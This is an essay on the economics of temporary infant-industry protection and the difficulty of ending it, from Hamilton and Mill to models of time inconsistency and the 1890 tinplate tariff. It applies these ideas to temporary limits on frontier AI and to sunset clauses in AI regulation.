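# Infant-industry protection and its end conditions as a model for temporary limits on frontier AI

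## The infant-industry argument and its possible use for AI

The infant-industry argument is a case for temporary trade protection for a young industry that cannot yet match established competitors but might do so after a period of learning. The government would protect the industry for some years and then withdraw the protection, which may be a tariff (a tax on imports), a quota (a cap on imports), a subsidy, a reserved market or a legal exemption. Economists have generally accepted the logic for two centuries, as Melitz notes in *When and how should infant industries be protected?* (2005), though they disagree about how often a real industry meets the conditions.

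A similar bargain now comes up in AI policy. Some people want temporary limits on the most capable AI systems, or on the chips they need, so that safety work can catch up. Others want to shelter AI companies from regulation temporarily. Both groups promise that the special treatment will end. Trade economists have developed tests for such promises, and there is a long record of how the promises turned out. No established literature appears to apply these tests to AI at length, so any such application is an inference from work on cloth, steel and tinplate.

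### From Hamilton to Bastable

In *Report on Manufactures* (1791), written when the United States was still mostly a farming country, Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury Secretary, addressed the objection that private investors would build factories without prompting wherever factories made sense. He replied that new producers faced foreign rivals who had already perfected the trade and who often received subsidies (then called "bounties") from their governments. In most cases, he thought, it was impracticable for a new industry to compete with a long-established one on equal terms. He argued that a duty might raise prices at first, but that home producers would in time compete with one another and sell more cheaply than the importers had, so that a temporary rise in price "must always be well compensated by a permanent reduction of it". This is not always true, and much of the later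 theory concerns when it fails.

Hamilton preferred bounties to duties. He calculated that a 1% duty on a foreign article, paid to the domestic producer as a bounty, would help that producer as much as a 2% duty while adding half as much to the import's price. Congress rejected the bounties but adopted virtually all of the proposed tariffs in early 1792, according to the economic historian Douglas Irwin in *The Aftermath of Hamilton's "Report on Manufactures"*. Hamilton also had a rough rule for ending support. He considered bounties for long-established manufactures nearly always questionable, because an industry that still needed help presumably faced some natural obstacle to success.

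The German economist Friedrich List turned the argument into a theory of national development. In *National System of Political Economy* (1841), he described import duties as a means of "industrial education". He argued that a poor and thinly populated country should trade freely at first, and that protection was justified only once the country had advanced so far that foreign manufactures held back its further growth. Competition among domestic firms would then keep them from becoming monopolists. List tied his conditions to a country's stage of development and set no date for protection to end.

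John Stuart Mill's support for temporary protection in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) carried unusual weight because he was a free trader. He accepted that one country often leads another in an industry only because it started earlier. Since private individuals would not fund the years of losses while workers learned the trade, he thought a temporary import duty might be the least inconvenient way for a nation to do so. There had to be good grounds to expect that the industry would later manage without the duty, and producers must never expect it to last beyond a fair trial. Later in the chapter, Mill called for a strict time limit and a duty that shrinks in its later years, and compared the arrangement to a patent. The requirement that the industry eventually survive without protection is now known as the Mill test.

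The infant-industry argument rests on what economists call learning by doing. An industry's costs fall as its cumulative output grows, because workers get quicker, managers find wasted steps, and suppliers learn what the factory needs. Protection therefore aims to keep the young industry producing, since a factory that stands idle for five years does not become more efficient.

The Irish economist Charles Francis Bastable recognized late in the nineteenth century that an industry can pass the Mill test and still not be worth protecting. In *Arvind Panagariya and Shruti Rajagopalan Talking Trade* (2022), a recorded conversation between the two economists, Panagariya explains that Hamilton and Mill had overlooked the need for later profits to be large enough to repay the early losses. The Bastable test therefore requires that the later gains, discounted to the present, exceed the costs of protection.

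Suppose that protection costs a country 100 a year for five years, and that the mature industry then yields 60 a year from year 6 through year 20. Without discounting, the country pays 500 and receives 900. With a discount rate of 5% a year, 105 received a year from now is worth 100 today. The present value of the costs is then about 433 and that of the gains about 488, a net gain of about 55, so the industry passes.

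Now let protection run for one more year, with the horizon still at year 20. In year 6 the country pays 100 where it would have gained 60. That swing of 160 is worth about 119 today, and the net value drops to about −64. The industry passes the Mill test in both versions, since it stands on its own from year 7 at the latest. Yet an overrun of less than six months would already have used up the whole gain, and the date of removal decides the verdict. (So can the discount rate: above roughly 6.4%, even the five-year programme loses.)

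The example assumes that protection is as expensive in its last year as in its first, and that it cancels that year's gain entirely. If an extra year of leftover protection only cut the gain from 60 to 30, the net value would still be about +33. Late removal does the most damage when protection is still heavy at the time it should end, which is a good reason for the shrinking duty Mill wanted.

### Who keeps the learning

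If an industry's later gains exceed its early losses, as Bastable's test requires, a firm could borrow to cover those losses and repay its lenders out of the later profits. The test alone therefore doesn't explain why a government should intervene.

Panagariya answers with a hypothetical market for widgets. Buyers want a million widgets today and a million tomorrow, and imports cost $90 each in both periods. A domestic firm can make them for $100 each today and, after learning from experience, for $79 each tomorrow. It loses $10 per widget today and gains $11 per widget tomorrow, so with a discount rate of zero, the project is worth $1 million to the country. If the lower cost tomorrow is available only to the firm that produced today, that firm can borrow $10 million from a bank to cover its initial loss and repay the loan from its later gains. It doesn't need a tariff, provided that the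 capital market works properly.

If the know-how leaks, new firms enter in the second period, also at a cost of $79 but with no losses to recover. Competition drives the price down to $79, and the pioneer never gets its $10 million back. Firms foresee this, so none goes first. A $10 tariff in the first period lets the pioneer break even at $100, and the government can remove the tariff in the second.

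The learning must therefore spill over to other firms, a requirement economists usually call the Kemp test, after Murray Kemp's 1960 article on what he called the Mill–Bastable dogma. Panagariya credits James Meade with distinguishing internal from external gains in 1955. Mill had at least hinted at the distinction when he remarked that speculators would hardly accept losses "in order that their successors may be benefited by their ruin". A few decades after Mill, Henry Sidgwick put the idea more generally in his own *The Principles of Political Economy*, observing that an outlay may repay the community even though no private capitalist could expect to recover it. A trade textbook from Macmillan uses the example of semiconductors, where firms often copy one another's successful innovations.

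Robert Baldwin objected in 1969 that even when learning spills over to rivals, the case for protection depends on how it spreads. Suppose workers acquire a skill that is worth $11 a widget to whoever has it, and they take it with them to their next employer. Workers who know this should accept correspondingly lower pay while they train, which reduces the pioneer's cost from $100 to $89, just under the import price. As Panagariya presents it, the objection shows that advocates of protection often assume a spillover without explaining how it happens. But the objection holds only if trainees can live on the lower wage and trust that the skill will pay later, and it does not cover a rival that copies a finished design without paying anyone for it. Whether an industry passes the Kemp test therefore depends on how knowledge spreads in that industry, which the general theory cannot determine.

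### When to protect, and with what

Marc Melitz's model makes the tests easier to apply. In it, a young domestic industry competes with a mature foreign one whose costs no longer change. Domestic unit cost starts high and falls with cumulative output until learning stops. Knowledge spreads fully among domestic firms but not abroad. A planner aims to maximize the home country's total welfare over a fixed period.

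Melitz's main simplification is the "fixed learning cost". For every unit that the industry makes while it is learning, take the gap between the current cost and the eventual floor, and add up the gaps. In symbols this is ∫[c(Q) − c*] dQ, taken from zero output up to the output at which learning ends, where c(Q) is the unit cost after Q units and c* is the floor. The total does not depend on how fast the industry moves along the curve, and for that reason the planner can treat it like an entry fee. Under the best subsidy policy, protection passes the test if

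(years in the planning period) × (annual benefit of having the mature industry) > fixed learning cost.

For example, if unit cost falls in a straight line from $100 to $60 over the first 1,000 units, the entry fee is half of $40 × 1,000, or $20,000. A country that gains $2,500 a year from having the mature product recovers the fee in eight years. If the same fall in cost takes 2,000 units, the fee doubles to $40,000 and takes 16 years to recover.

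The formula applies when the industry would never start without help. It implies that a very low eventual cost does not by itself justify protection, because a high starting cost or slow learning can outweigh it. It also implies that the case for protection is weaker when the home and foreign products are close substitutes. If the two will end up equally cheap and nearly identical, buyers gain almost nothing from having both, and the fee is wasted. Only a clear cost advantage at maturity could justify protecting such an industry.

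Melitz starts, as Hamilton did, with the production subsidy, which is best if the government can afford it and adjust it freely. With negligible discounting, the right subsidy per unit equals the amount by which learning will still reduce unit cost. In the example, it is $40 at the start, $15 once cost has fallen to $75, and nothing at $60. A tariff is worse because it also raises the price of the foreign product above its real cost, so some industries that would merit a subsidy do not merit a tariff.

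That ranking assumes that officials can keep lowering the tariff, which governments often cannot do. A fixed tariff is either too low to help at the start or too high at the end, and it keeps distorting purchases long after the learning is over. The protection from a fixed quota can fade without any official acting. Suppose the government caps imports at the amount people will want once the home industry has matured. Early on, buyers want far more imports than that, so the cap gives strong protection. As home costs fall, buyers choose to switch to home products, until the cap no longer restricts anyone. In Melitz's version with linear demand and products halfway between unrelated and identical, the cap in the example is equivalent to a tariff of $20 at the start, $7.50 when the home cost falls to $75, and zero at maturity.

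The quota also requires less information. A government must know foreign costs, demand and the eventual domestic cost to set it, but not how long the learning will take. Firms may know that, and a subsidy or tariff tied to their progress gives them a strong reason to misreport it. Melitz concludes that a fixed quota is always better than a fixed tariff in this setting and may be better than a fixed subsidy. This is not a general defence of quotas, which raise less revenue and weaken competition when firms have market power. Melitz adds in a footnote that the quota's advantage also weakens if nobody can estimate the eventual cost, which matters a good deal for AI.

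### Two ways to apply the argument to AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can leave the frontier without changing if a better one appears. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Developers have often built more capable models by using more compute. Because chips are physical goods that officials can count or stop at a border, compute is an obvious thing to limit.

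The infant-industry argument applies to temporary limits on frontier AI in two different ways, depending on whether the infant is safety capacity or the AI industry itself. Safety capacity is the combined ability of alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend), model testing, regulators and outside defences to handle frontier AI.

| | Ordinary trade case | Safety capacity as infant | AI industry as infant |
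|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor or burden held back | Mature foreign producers | Frontier AI development | Regulation and liability, which may favour rivals elsewhere |
| Form of protection | Subsidy, tariff or quota | Limits on training, release or chips | Temporary exemption from rules |
| Who pays meanwhile | Consumers and taxpayers | Developers, and people who would have gained from faster AI | People harmed by AI systems who lose a remedy |
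| Mill test | Industry survives without the tariff | Safety capacity copes with frontier AI once the limit ends | Developers stay viable under ordinary law |
| Bastable test | Later output repays early losses | Later reduction in harm repays the delay | Later benefits repay the harm done under the exemption |

If safety capacity is treated as the infant industry, the Kemp test is the easiest to meet. A company that finds a reliable way to detect dangerous behaviour in a model captures only a small part of the benefit, because rivals can copy the method and most of the people it protects are not the company's customers. Private investors will therefore probably fund too little of this work.

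The infant-industry argument supports helping safety research, but it does not yet justify a limit on frontier development. Melitz ranks subsidies first, which here would mean paying directly for safety research and testing. A tariff helps an infant industry only because buyers switch to its product, and in Melitz's model the best tariff is zero if the domestic and imported goods are unrelated. Similarly, a limit on frontier development would help safety work only if researchers, money and chips moved into it, and they might not. A limit could also slow learning, since some safety research requires studying the newest models.

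Two considerations point the other way. The first is that regulators and researchers learn partly by study, so extra time helps them in a way that it does not help an idle factory. The second is that Melitz's foreign producers have finished learning, whereas frontier developers are still improving, so a well-funded safety field could get better every year and still fall further behind. Whether a limit passes the Mill test therefore depends on both the progress made under it and the pace of frontier development after it ends. The Bastable test is harder still, because the main gain is a lower chance of harm, which has no market price.

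The analogy looks closer to the original argument if the AI industry is the infant, and the Kemp test then becomes the obstacle. Know-how does spread between firms when staff change employers, as in Panagariya's example. But developers that can raise money against expected profits are like the firm with the bank loan, and do not need protection on this ground. Melitz's assumption that learning stays within the country also fits AI poorly, because foreign rivals can use published research and openly released models.

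Another difficulty is that an AI developer exempt from liability practises building AI but gets less practice in building it under liability, which is the skill that matters for the Mill test of a legal shelter. A steel mill behind a tariff, by contrast, practises making steel, which it must do well when the tariff goes. The difficulty is smaller if the exemption covers only paperwork, or the cost of complying with many conflicting local rules, and leaves the duty to prevent harm in place.

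### Ending on a date or on a result

Temporary measures can end through a sunset clause or an exit condition. A sunset clause ends a measure on a stated date unless lawmakers renew it. For example, a ban on training runs above a certain amount of compute might last until the end of 2029. An exit condition is a stated result that must come about before the government eases or ends the measure. The same ban would have an exit condition if it stayed in force until independent testers could detect a specified kind of dangerous behaviour. Mill wanted elements of both, namely a strict time limit and good grounds for expecting the industry to become independent within it.

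A fixed end date is easy to verify and lets everyone plan, but the limit may lapse while safety capacity is still too weak. An exit condition avoids this by keeping the limit in place until a required result is reached, but the limit may then last too long, because the result may never come or no one may be willing to certify it. An exit condition also depends on information from developers, who would have reason to report that safety capacity is ready, and from an agency whose budget depends on the limit, which would have reason to deny it. A law can combine the two approaches, for instance by setting a final date and allowing earlier release if the result comes first.

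Melitz's quota suggests a limit that loosens by itself as the infant matures. An import quota stops restricting people because they come to want fewer imports. A fixed cap on compute does not work that way, since developers' demand for compute may keep growing whatever happens to safety capacity. The cap would then restrict them more each year, while better algorithms allowed ever more capable models beneath it. A closer equivalent would let developers train or release only models that testers can adequately assess, so that the permitted level rises with the testers' ability. Somebody would then have to judge that ability, whereas the quota's great advantage in trade was that nobody had to measure the infant's progress. Such a judgement, like a decision on whether to renew a sunset clause, is open to capture (the distortion of a public measure to serve the firms or groups it affects) and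 to time inconsistency, where a promise that was best to make is no longer best to keep when its date arrives.

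## Why temporary protection is hard to end

A government that gives a young industry temporary protection has to decide to end it twice, first when it promises an end date and again when that date arrives. By then the industry has workers, creditors and political allies, and ending protection may mean closing factories, even if it seemed sensible when promised. Since the 1980s economists have built formal models of this second decision. In some, protection persists because the industry fails to mature, and in others because it succeeds.

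### A firm that gains by staying weak

In Aaron Tornell's model in *Inconsistencia dinámica de los programas proteccionistas* (1989), political bargaining fixes a minimum number of jobs in an industry. The government would prefer free trade but must deliver the jobs, so it announces a three-period programme. The tariff in period 1 is high enough to secure the jobs at once, because new equipment takes a period to reduce costs. The government offers a further tariff in period 2 as a reward for investing, and promises free trade in period 3.

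Tornell treats the industry as a single domestic firm, which decides in period 1 how much to spend on equipment. If it spends enough, it can employ the agreed number of workers in period 3 without a tariff. If it spends less, free trade would force layoffs. The same political pressure then returns, and because nobody can lower the firm's costs at short notice, the government grants whatever tariff keeps the jobs. The tariff rate is w/(pF) − 1, where w is the wage and pF is the value, at world prices, of what the last of the agreed workers produces. If that worker earns $100 and produces $80 worth of goods, the tariff must be 25%. If better equipment raises the worker's output to $100, the tariff is zero.

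The firm can foresee that the government will renew protection if it is still uncompetitive. Suppose it needs ten machines to become competitive, and the government has set the period-2 tariff so that the tenth machine, which costs $100, brings in exactly $100. The firm would buy all ten if it believed free trade was coming. But if it expects renewal, it also counts the tariff it would lose by becoming competitive. If that tariff is worth $15, the tenth machine effectively costs $115, so the firm doesn't buy it. Tornell proves that under such a programme the firm always invests too little to become competitive, so the government always has to renew protection.

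Tyson and Zysman proposed a remedy in 1983, which was to pay only firms that invest. Tornell agrees that this would work if all aid could be conditional. But an industry that cannot borrow needs unconditional aid before its new equipment starts to earn a return, and it can spend that aid on anything. Making the conditional payment larger does not solve the problem either. A government that pays a large subsidy in period 2 will presumably pay another in period 4 if the firm is still behind. A firm that underinvests therefore gives up a large subsidy now for a large one later, a trade that only a very impatient firm would refuse.

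An industry can escape this trap if it would earn more on the world market than from another round of protection, because it will then invest and let the tariff expire. Tornell also thought Japan had avoided the problem by helping only the strongest firms in each target sector, so weaker firms could not count on a rescue. Japan's record with declining industries was worse. A temporary law of 1978 gave depressed industries such as aluminium and steel subsidies and an antitrust exemption to help them shed surplus capacity. The firms did not speed up their cuts, and when the law expired in 1983 the government renewed it for five years under another name.

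Tornell's argument depends heavily on the assumption that the political demand for jobs is as strong in period 3 as in period 1. If displaced workers can easily find other jobs, or the governing coalition changes, the firm takes a risk by waiting for a rescue.

### Deadlines that both sides would rather reopen

In Tornell's model, the government always gives in. Matsuyama (1990), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Trade Liberalization Game*, asked whether a government could instead use the threat of future liberalization to make the firm invest. The game has no final period, and each side can see what the other has done. The threat is credible only if it is part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each side would want to carry out its plan at every point the game might reach, including after a broken promise.

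All the equilibria in which neither side randomizes are cyclical, and one of them, surprisingly, delivers the best possible temporary protection. Roughly, a government that lets one deadline pass must expect the firm to wait another round before investing, so opening the market on time is less harmful than extending protection.

But this equilibrium is not "renegotiation-proof". If the firm is not ready by the deadline, the government fears that relenting would lead to a long delay, but that delay would happen only because both sides expect it. Both would do better by agreeing on a short extension in return for prompt investment than under the threatened liberalization. A firm that foresees such an agreement has little reason to fear the deadline. Matsuyama also finds exactly one equilibrium in which each side always behaves the same way in the same situation. In that equilibrium, both sides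 randomize, and the calendar date does not affect their behavior.

If the two parties can always reopen their bargain, an outside party might stop them. Gómez Galvarriato and Guerrero-Luchtenberg (2004), in *Impatience, International Competitiveness, and Political Constraints*, read the earlier models as implying that only something like a trade treaty can make the threat to end protection credible. They then assume a credible opening date and ask whether firms will be ready for it. In their model, two domestic firms, one more patient than the other, can install a foreign technology that raises costs at first and lowers them later. If both are patient enough, both modernize and temporary protection works. A sufficiently impatient firm ignores the distant profits, keeps its old machines and shuts down when the market opens. Neither firm starts modernizing if the market opens before the technology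 could be fully installed, or if the political cost of modernizing is too high.

The Mexican textile industry is a historical example of protection that was hard to end. Around 1911, one of its most modern firms could compete with English cloth on price. An industry-wide labour contract, legally binding from 1927, then fixed piece rates and limited each weaver to 6 looms, although a weaver could tend 20 automatic ones. Because better machines could not reduce labour costs under these terms, firms had no reason to buy them. The parties renewed the terms unchanged until at least 1951, and the government raised tariffs to sustain the arrangement. When it finally cut tariffs after 1985, few of these firms survived. Each postponement had saved jobs temporarily but made the eventual opening to foreign competition more destructive.

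Firms that expect later help may produce too much rather than hold back. In *Time Consistency, Learning by Doing and Infant-Industry Protection*, Leahy and Neary (1994) model an exporting firm whose government gains most by subsidizing low-cost producers. The firm therefore overproduces early on to lower its costs and earn a larger subsidy later. Contrary to the usual infant-industry advice, a government that cannot commit itself in advance should give a smaller early subsidy, and the faster the firm learns, the smaller that subsidy should be.

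Their formulas show how large the reversal can be. Suppose there is one foreign rival and no discounting, and each early unit of output reduces later unit cost by half as much as an extra unit of sales reduces the price. A government that can commit should pay twice the early subsidy it would pay without learning, while a government that cannot commit should pay nothing. Welfare is the same in both cases if the government sets the subsidy correctly. In *Time-Consistent Protection with Learning by Doing*, Miravete is even more optimistic, finding that learning effects alone can overcome a government's lack of commitment.

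A government may also break its word without any manoeuvring by firms. In *Discretionary Trade Policy and Excessive Protection*, Staiger and Tabellini (1987) consider a benevolent government that wants to redistribute income. Protection redistributes more when it is unexpected, so the government is tempted to introduce it by surprise. Because people anticipate this, the government ends up providing too much protection.

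### When only the industry knows whether it has matured

The best evidence that an industry has matured is usually in its own accounts. *Private Information and Optimal Infant Industry Protection* (Ravikumar, Riezman and Zhang, 2025) derives the best policy for a government that cannot see those accounts. In the model, the industry starts with a high unit cost, and the government pays a subsidy that covers the gap with foreign producers. The cost may fall permanently to the foreign level at any moment, and higher output makes this more likely. The government observes output and imports but not the fall in cost, so an industry that has matured can conceal it and keep collecting the subsidy as pure profit.

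An industry will report honestly that it has matured only if the government offers a reward at least as large as the subsidies it would collect by keeping quiet. If the programme will pay $100 million a year for five more years, the reward for reporting maturity today must be at least $500 million, ignoring discounting. With one year left, it need only be $100 million. The government therefore pays the fifth year's subsidy either to an industry that still needs it or as part of the reward to one that does not. The later the year, the more likely it is that the industry has already matured and that the money produces no further learning.

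The best plan therefore reduces protection over time, and at every date it provides less than the government would if it could see the industry's costs. Some industries will never mature under this plan. The probability that an industry does is (C − c)/C, where c is its starting cost disadvantage and C is the largest disadvantage at which protection would be worthwhile. If C is $100, an industry that starts $40 behind has a 60% chance of maturing, and one that starts $80 behind has a 20% chance. Ravikumar and colleagues conclude that good policy does not require certainty that an industry will pass the Mill test, since under the best plan the government sometimes gives up on an infant industry.

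If a new government takes office in year 3 and the industry still reports high costs, the new government will reset protection to its original level, as Ravikumar, Riezman and Zhang show in the 2022 version of the paper. The first government had promised low support from year 3 onward partly to limit the cost of the rewards in years 1 and 2. That reason no longer applies once those years are over, so the new government faces the same problem its predecessor faced at the start. An industry that expects the reset has less reason to report honestly in year 1.

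If costs are public, this temptation disappears. The best plan is then constant support until costs fall, with no reward for reporting, and every later government wants to continue it. Even with hidden costs, a government could choose a constant level of support that its successors would not want to change. Support would then be lower at first, and higher later, than under the best plan for hidden costs. The industry would be certain to mature eventually, but the country would be worse off because it would pay too much in the late years.

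This result seems to conflict with a 1995 model by Wright. Gómez Galvarriato and Guerrero-Luchtenberg cite that model for the finding that time inconsistency persists even when everyone can observe a firm's effort and costs. The conflict probably comes from differences in what the firm controls. In the model of Ravikumar and colleagues, the government sets and pays for the output that drives learning, so an industry with visible costs gains nothing by holding back. In Tornell's model, the firm chooses its own investment, and the government rescues it even though everyone can see that it is weak. Open accounts would prevent an industry from hiding its maturity, but not from deliberately staying immature.

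Ravikumar and colleagues also show that the government can do without reports. At the start, it sets up a fund that pays the industry a fixed amount per unit of output until the money runs out, and it requires a minimum output along the way. An industry that matures early keeps the rest of the money as profit, so it has no reason to delay. The scheme still assumes that the government can bind itself, because a later government that found the fund empty and the industry uncompetitive could refill it.

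### A tariff that rises when the industry succeeds

The industries in these models keep their protection because they are weak or pretend to be. *Infant Industry and Political Economy of Trade Protection* (Xu, 2006) describes an industry that keeps its protection because it has become strong. A developing country has too few skilled people to run a high-tech industry under free trade, but skills accumulate as the industry operates. The tariff the industry needs to survive therefore falls each year until it reaches zero.

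Xu's government cares about national welfare and also about political contributions. The owners of the relevant skills form a lobby, and the tariff that results from their lobbying alone is

[(1 − α)/(a + α)] × [X/(−M′)],

where α is the share of the population that belongs to the lobby, a is the weight that the government gives to welfare, X is the industry's output, and −M′ measures how strongly imports fall when the price rises. Since X is on top, the lobby's tariff grows with the industry. It is also higher when few people share the gains, because most of the cost then falls on others.

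Each year the government sets the higher of two tariffs, the one the industry needs and the one its lobby can obtain. Suppose the needed tariff starts at 40% and falls by 5 points a year, while the lobby's tariff starts at 4% and rises by 4 points a year. The actual tariff falls until year 4, when both are 20%, and then rises. By year 8 the industry needs no protection, but the tariff is 36%. Xu calls this path V-shaped. The early protection creates the later lobby, because without it the industry would not exist.

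A government that looked only at the first four years would conclude that its phase-out was on schedule. The shrinking duty that Mill recommended therefore does not guarantee that protection will end, because the last cuts come when the industry is large enough to resist them.

Trade negotiations can counteract the rise. In Xu's model, foreign exporters lobby against the tariff through their own government, which brings it back down to the level the industry needs, the lowest the developing country will accept. Xu applies the model to China, whose average tariff fell from 36% in 1993 to 23% in 1996 and 10% in 2005 as the country negotiated its entry into the World Trade Organization and then joined. In the 1997 cuts, the tariff on televisions fell from 50% to 35%, while the tariff on cars, a younger industry in China, fell only from 120% to 100%. This pattern fits the model, but it does not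 show that the tariffs helped these industries mature or that China would have cut them without foreign pressure.

### Haberler's claim and how to test it

In a 1936 passage that Kerr (2021) quotes in *Generalized System of Preferences and Graduation*, the economist Gottfried Haberler wrote that nearly every industrial tariff began as an infant-industry tariff, with a promise to remove it once the industry had grown. "But, in fact, this moment never arrives", he wrote, because the interested parties are never willing to give up the duty.

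If this claim is taken literally, one counterexample would refute it. The counterexample would be a duty that a government justified on infant-industry grounds and removed roughly when promised, without replacing it with another form of protection, and the industry would have to survive. A few such cases would not show how often removal happens, which is the more useful question. To answer that, a researcher would have to list all the infant-industry tariffs granted in some period and follow each one to its end. A study that began with the tariffs still in force today would include only the ones that had lasted.

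Haberler also combines a claim about outcomes, that duties become permanent, with a claim about motives, that protected firms oppose their removal. China's tariff cuts count against the first claim but not the second, since protected firms may still have opposed every cut. In the Mexican textile industry, the moment to remove protection did arrive, decades late, and most of the firms failed. That contradicts Haberler's "never" but supports nearly everything else in his warning.

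Kerr describes a trade preference that does end regularly. Under the Generalized System of Preferences, rich countries charge lower tariffs on certain goods from developing countries until the exporter "graduates". In the United States, a country can lose the preference for a product once it supplies more than half of US imports of that product, or a quarter if officials have already found the country sufficiently competitive. In January 1988 President Reagan gave notice that Hong Kong, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan would leave the American scheme a year later.

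These endings are easier because automatic triggers leave less to lobby about, and because the firms that lose the preference are abroad while domestic competitors press for its removal. A government that ends an infant-industry tariff, by contrast, has to disappoint its own producers. Graduation also doesn't prove maturity, since the European Union has restored preferences to some countries after their exports fell back below its thresholds. The system as a whole has been harder to end than individual preferences. It began in 1971 under a ten-year waiver from the normal trade rules, and in 1979 governments in effect made the waiver permanent.

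### Sunset clauses and the power of the default

Legislators also write end dates into laws outside trade. In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, favours sunset clauses for AI regulation but concedes that they have often worked less well in practice than in theory. Legislators may win over opponents by promising a faithful review, but the temporary law can become permanent if the political mood shifts or the review omits something important. A vague clause also leaves firms unsure whether the law will last, so they do not know how far to adapt to it. Frazier gives no figure for how often legislatures renew such laws, and a raw renewal rate would be hard to interpret because legislators renew both laws that work and laws that a lobby has captured.

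There is more evidence on what reviews achieve, though it concerns agency regulations rather than expiring statutes. Frazier reports that nine US federal agencies reviewed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies, up to 2014, found that the agencies revised, clarified or eliminated text in 90% of them. The contrast suggests that a duty to review achieves little unless the administration in office takes it seriously. However, the 90% figure overstates how much the reviews changed, because it counts a clarified sentence the same as a repealed rule.

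The default matters because doing nothing is usually easier than passing a law. Suppose one chamber of a legislature wants to keep a measure and the other wants to end it. A permanent measure survives the deadlock, but one with a sunset clause lapses. The clause therefore transfers power from the measure's supporters to anyone who can block a vote. Even legislators who do not want the measure to end can use that power to demand weaker terms, or a favour on an unrelated bill, in exchange for renewal.

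When a tariff lapses by default, the protected industry is at a disadvantage because it must assemble a new majority for each renewal. In Tornell's model, the industry can recover the advantage by making sure that a lapse would lead to job losses. With a temporary limit on AI development, by contrast, the developers under the limit would gain from a lapse. They would need only to prevent a renewal vote, while supporters of the limit would have to win one.

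## Two American tariffs with an end written in: tinplate (1890) and motorcycles (1983)

Congress wrote a default of this kind into the McKinley Tariff of 1890. The act more than doubled the duty on tinplate (thin iron or steel sheets coated with tin, used for cans, oil drums and roofs), but the duty would lapse in 1897 unless American mills had reached a certain output by then. It remained in force after that deadline. In 1983, President Reagan put a tariff on large imported motorcycles to protect Harley-Davidson. The tariff was set to shrink each year and end after five, but it ended early.

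### A condition that rewarded growth with more protection

Before 1890 the United States made almost no tinplate, partly because of how the Treasury read a comma in the tariff law. An 1864 act put a duty of 2.5 cents a pound, then more than 50% of the price, on "tinplates, and iron galvanized or coated with any metal". The Treasury Secretary, William Fessenden, decided that a clerk had misplaced the comma and that the duty covered only tinplates coated with some other metal, which nobody made. The duty on ordinary tinplate was therefore 15%, as Douglas Irwin recounts in *Did Late-Nineteenth-Century U.S. Tariffs Promote Infant Industries?* (2000). Three American firms started production between 1872 and 1874, when prices were high, and all three had closed by 1877.

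William McKinley, who chaired the House committee in charge of tariffs, proposed a much higher duty on tinplate in 1890. Standard Oil, the canners and the roofers opposed it, and the House approved it by a single vote, 150 to 149. Opponents feared that buyers would pay more for tinplate and that nobody would build the mills. Senator Spooner of Wisconsin responded with an amendment that made keeping the duty depend on the industry's performance. The tinplate interests disliked the condition but could not refuse it.

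The duty on tinplate rose from 1 cent to 2.2 cents a pound on July 1, 1891. The lighter grades (under 63 pounds per hundred square feet) would enter free from October 1, 1897 unless the President was satisfied that American output of them had been large enough. In at least one of the six years to June 30, 1897, that output had to equal "one-third the amount of such plates imported" in any fiscal year between the act's passage and October 1, 1897.

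This was an easy test. If output equals a third of imports, home producers supply only a quarter of the market. The mills could also compare their best year with the lowest year of imports, and the duty would lower the target by reducing imports. If imports fell from 600 million pounds a year to 300 million, the target fell from 200 million to 100 million. The test measured quantity, so a mill's output counted even if it charged far more than its Welsh competitors. The paragraph also did not expressly require the sheet under the tin to be American, and many early mills imported the sheet from Wales and only dipped it in tin.

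The condition was also the reverse of what Mill had in mind. Protection would end if the industry failed to grow, but continue if it did grow, with no later date for removal. This limited the canners' losses if the experiment failed. It also meant that mills couldn't keep their tariff by staying small, which is one of the problems described in theories of failed removal. But it did nothing to stop an industry that had grown strong from defending a tariff it no longer needed.

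A clause of this type would be riskier in AI policy, though none of the work on tinplate discusses that. When a tariff lapses because an industry has failed, consumers get cheaper tins. Suppose a limit on frontier AI lapsed unless safety testers reached a set level of ability by a certain year. The testers would have a strong reason to improve, but if they fell short, the limit would lapse just when they were least able to assess new models.

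The same act contained a similar clause for tin metal. *The New Competition* (1912) says the owners of "supposed tin mines" worked behind the scenes for the tinplate duty, on condition that Congress also tax imported tin. Congress set a duty of 4 cents a pound from July 1893, to end in July 1895 unless American mines had produced more than 5,000 tons in one year. The mines barely developed, and imports of tin rose from about 35 million pounds in 1890 to about 61 million in 1893. The metals schedule of the 1894 tariff act no longer contained a duty on tin. Congress could presumably drop it easily because there was hardly a tin-mining industry to defend it.

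The tinplate condition never took effect either, in this case because Congress rewrote the tariff before the deadline. In 1894 the Democrats, by then in control, set the tinplate duty at 1.2 cents from October of that year, in a paragraph with no output test or end date. The Republicans returned to power and raised the duty to 1.5 cents on July 24, 1897, about ten weeks before the original deadline, again with no end date. The mills would almost certainly have passed the test, since their output had matched imports by 1896. Both rate changes came from ordinary party politics, and no President had to decide whether the industry had earned its protection.

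### What the tinplate duty bought

The United States had hardly any tinplate industry in 1890, though people still credit McKinley with saving it, as Woods and Wong (2025) noted in *President McKinley implemented steep tariffs to protect industry*, a radio report that featured Irwin. By 1899 there were 57 firms, and American producers held nearly 90% of the home market. By about 1910 American tinplate was cheaper than British, and the country had become a net exporter. On those figures, the industry passes the Mill test.

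Irwin examined whether the American tinplate industry would have developed without the 1890 tariff. The main obstacle had been the price of iron, which also carried a heavy duty. Iron and steel made up about two-thirds of the value of tinplate. If a batch of tinplate sold for $90 on the world market and contained $60 worth of iron, a Welsh mill would have $30 left for wages, tin and profit. With American duties of 25% on tinplate and 75% on iron, an American mill could sell the batch for $112.50 but would pay $105 for the iron, leaving only $7.50. Through most of the 1880s American bar iron cost roughly 70% more than British iron, but by 1900 the difference had almost disappeared.

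Learning by doing mattered little. Irwin estimated from prices between 1869 and 1913 that doubling cumulative output lowered costs by about 2%, no more than a 3% fall in the price of iron would have. Much of the know-how came with Welsh tinners who emigrated to work in the new mills, and some mills imported all their equipment from Wales. To win Spooner's vote, the leading American firm had agreed to open its works to prospective competitors and their engineers, which practically guaranteed the spillovers that the Kemp test requires. But American firms could get most of the knowledge they needed by hiring Welsh tinners.

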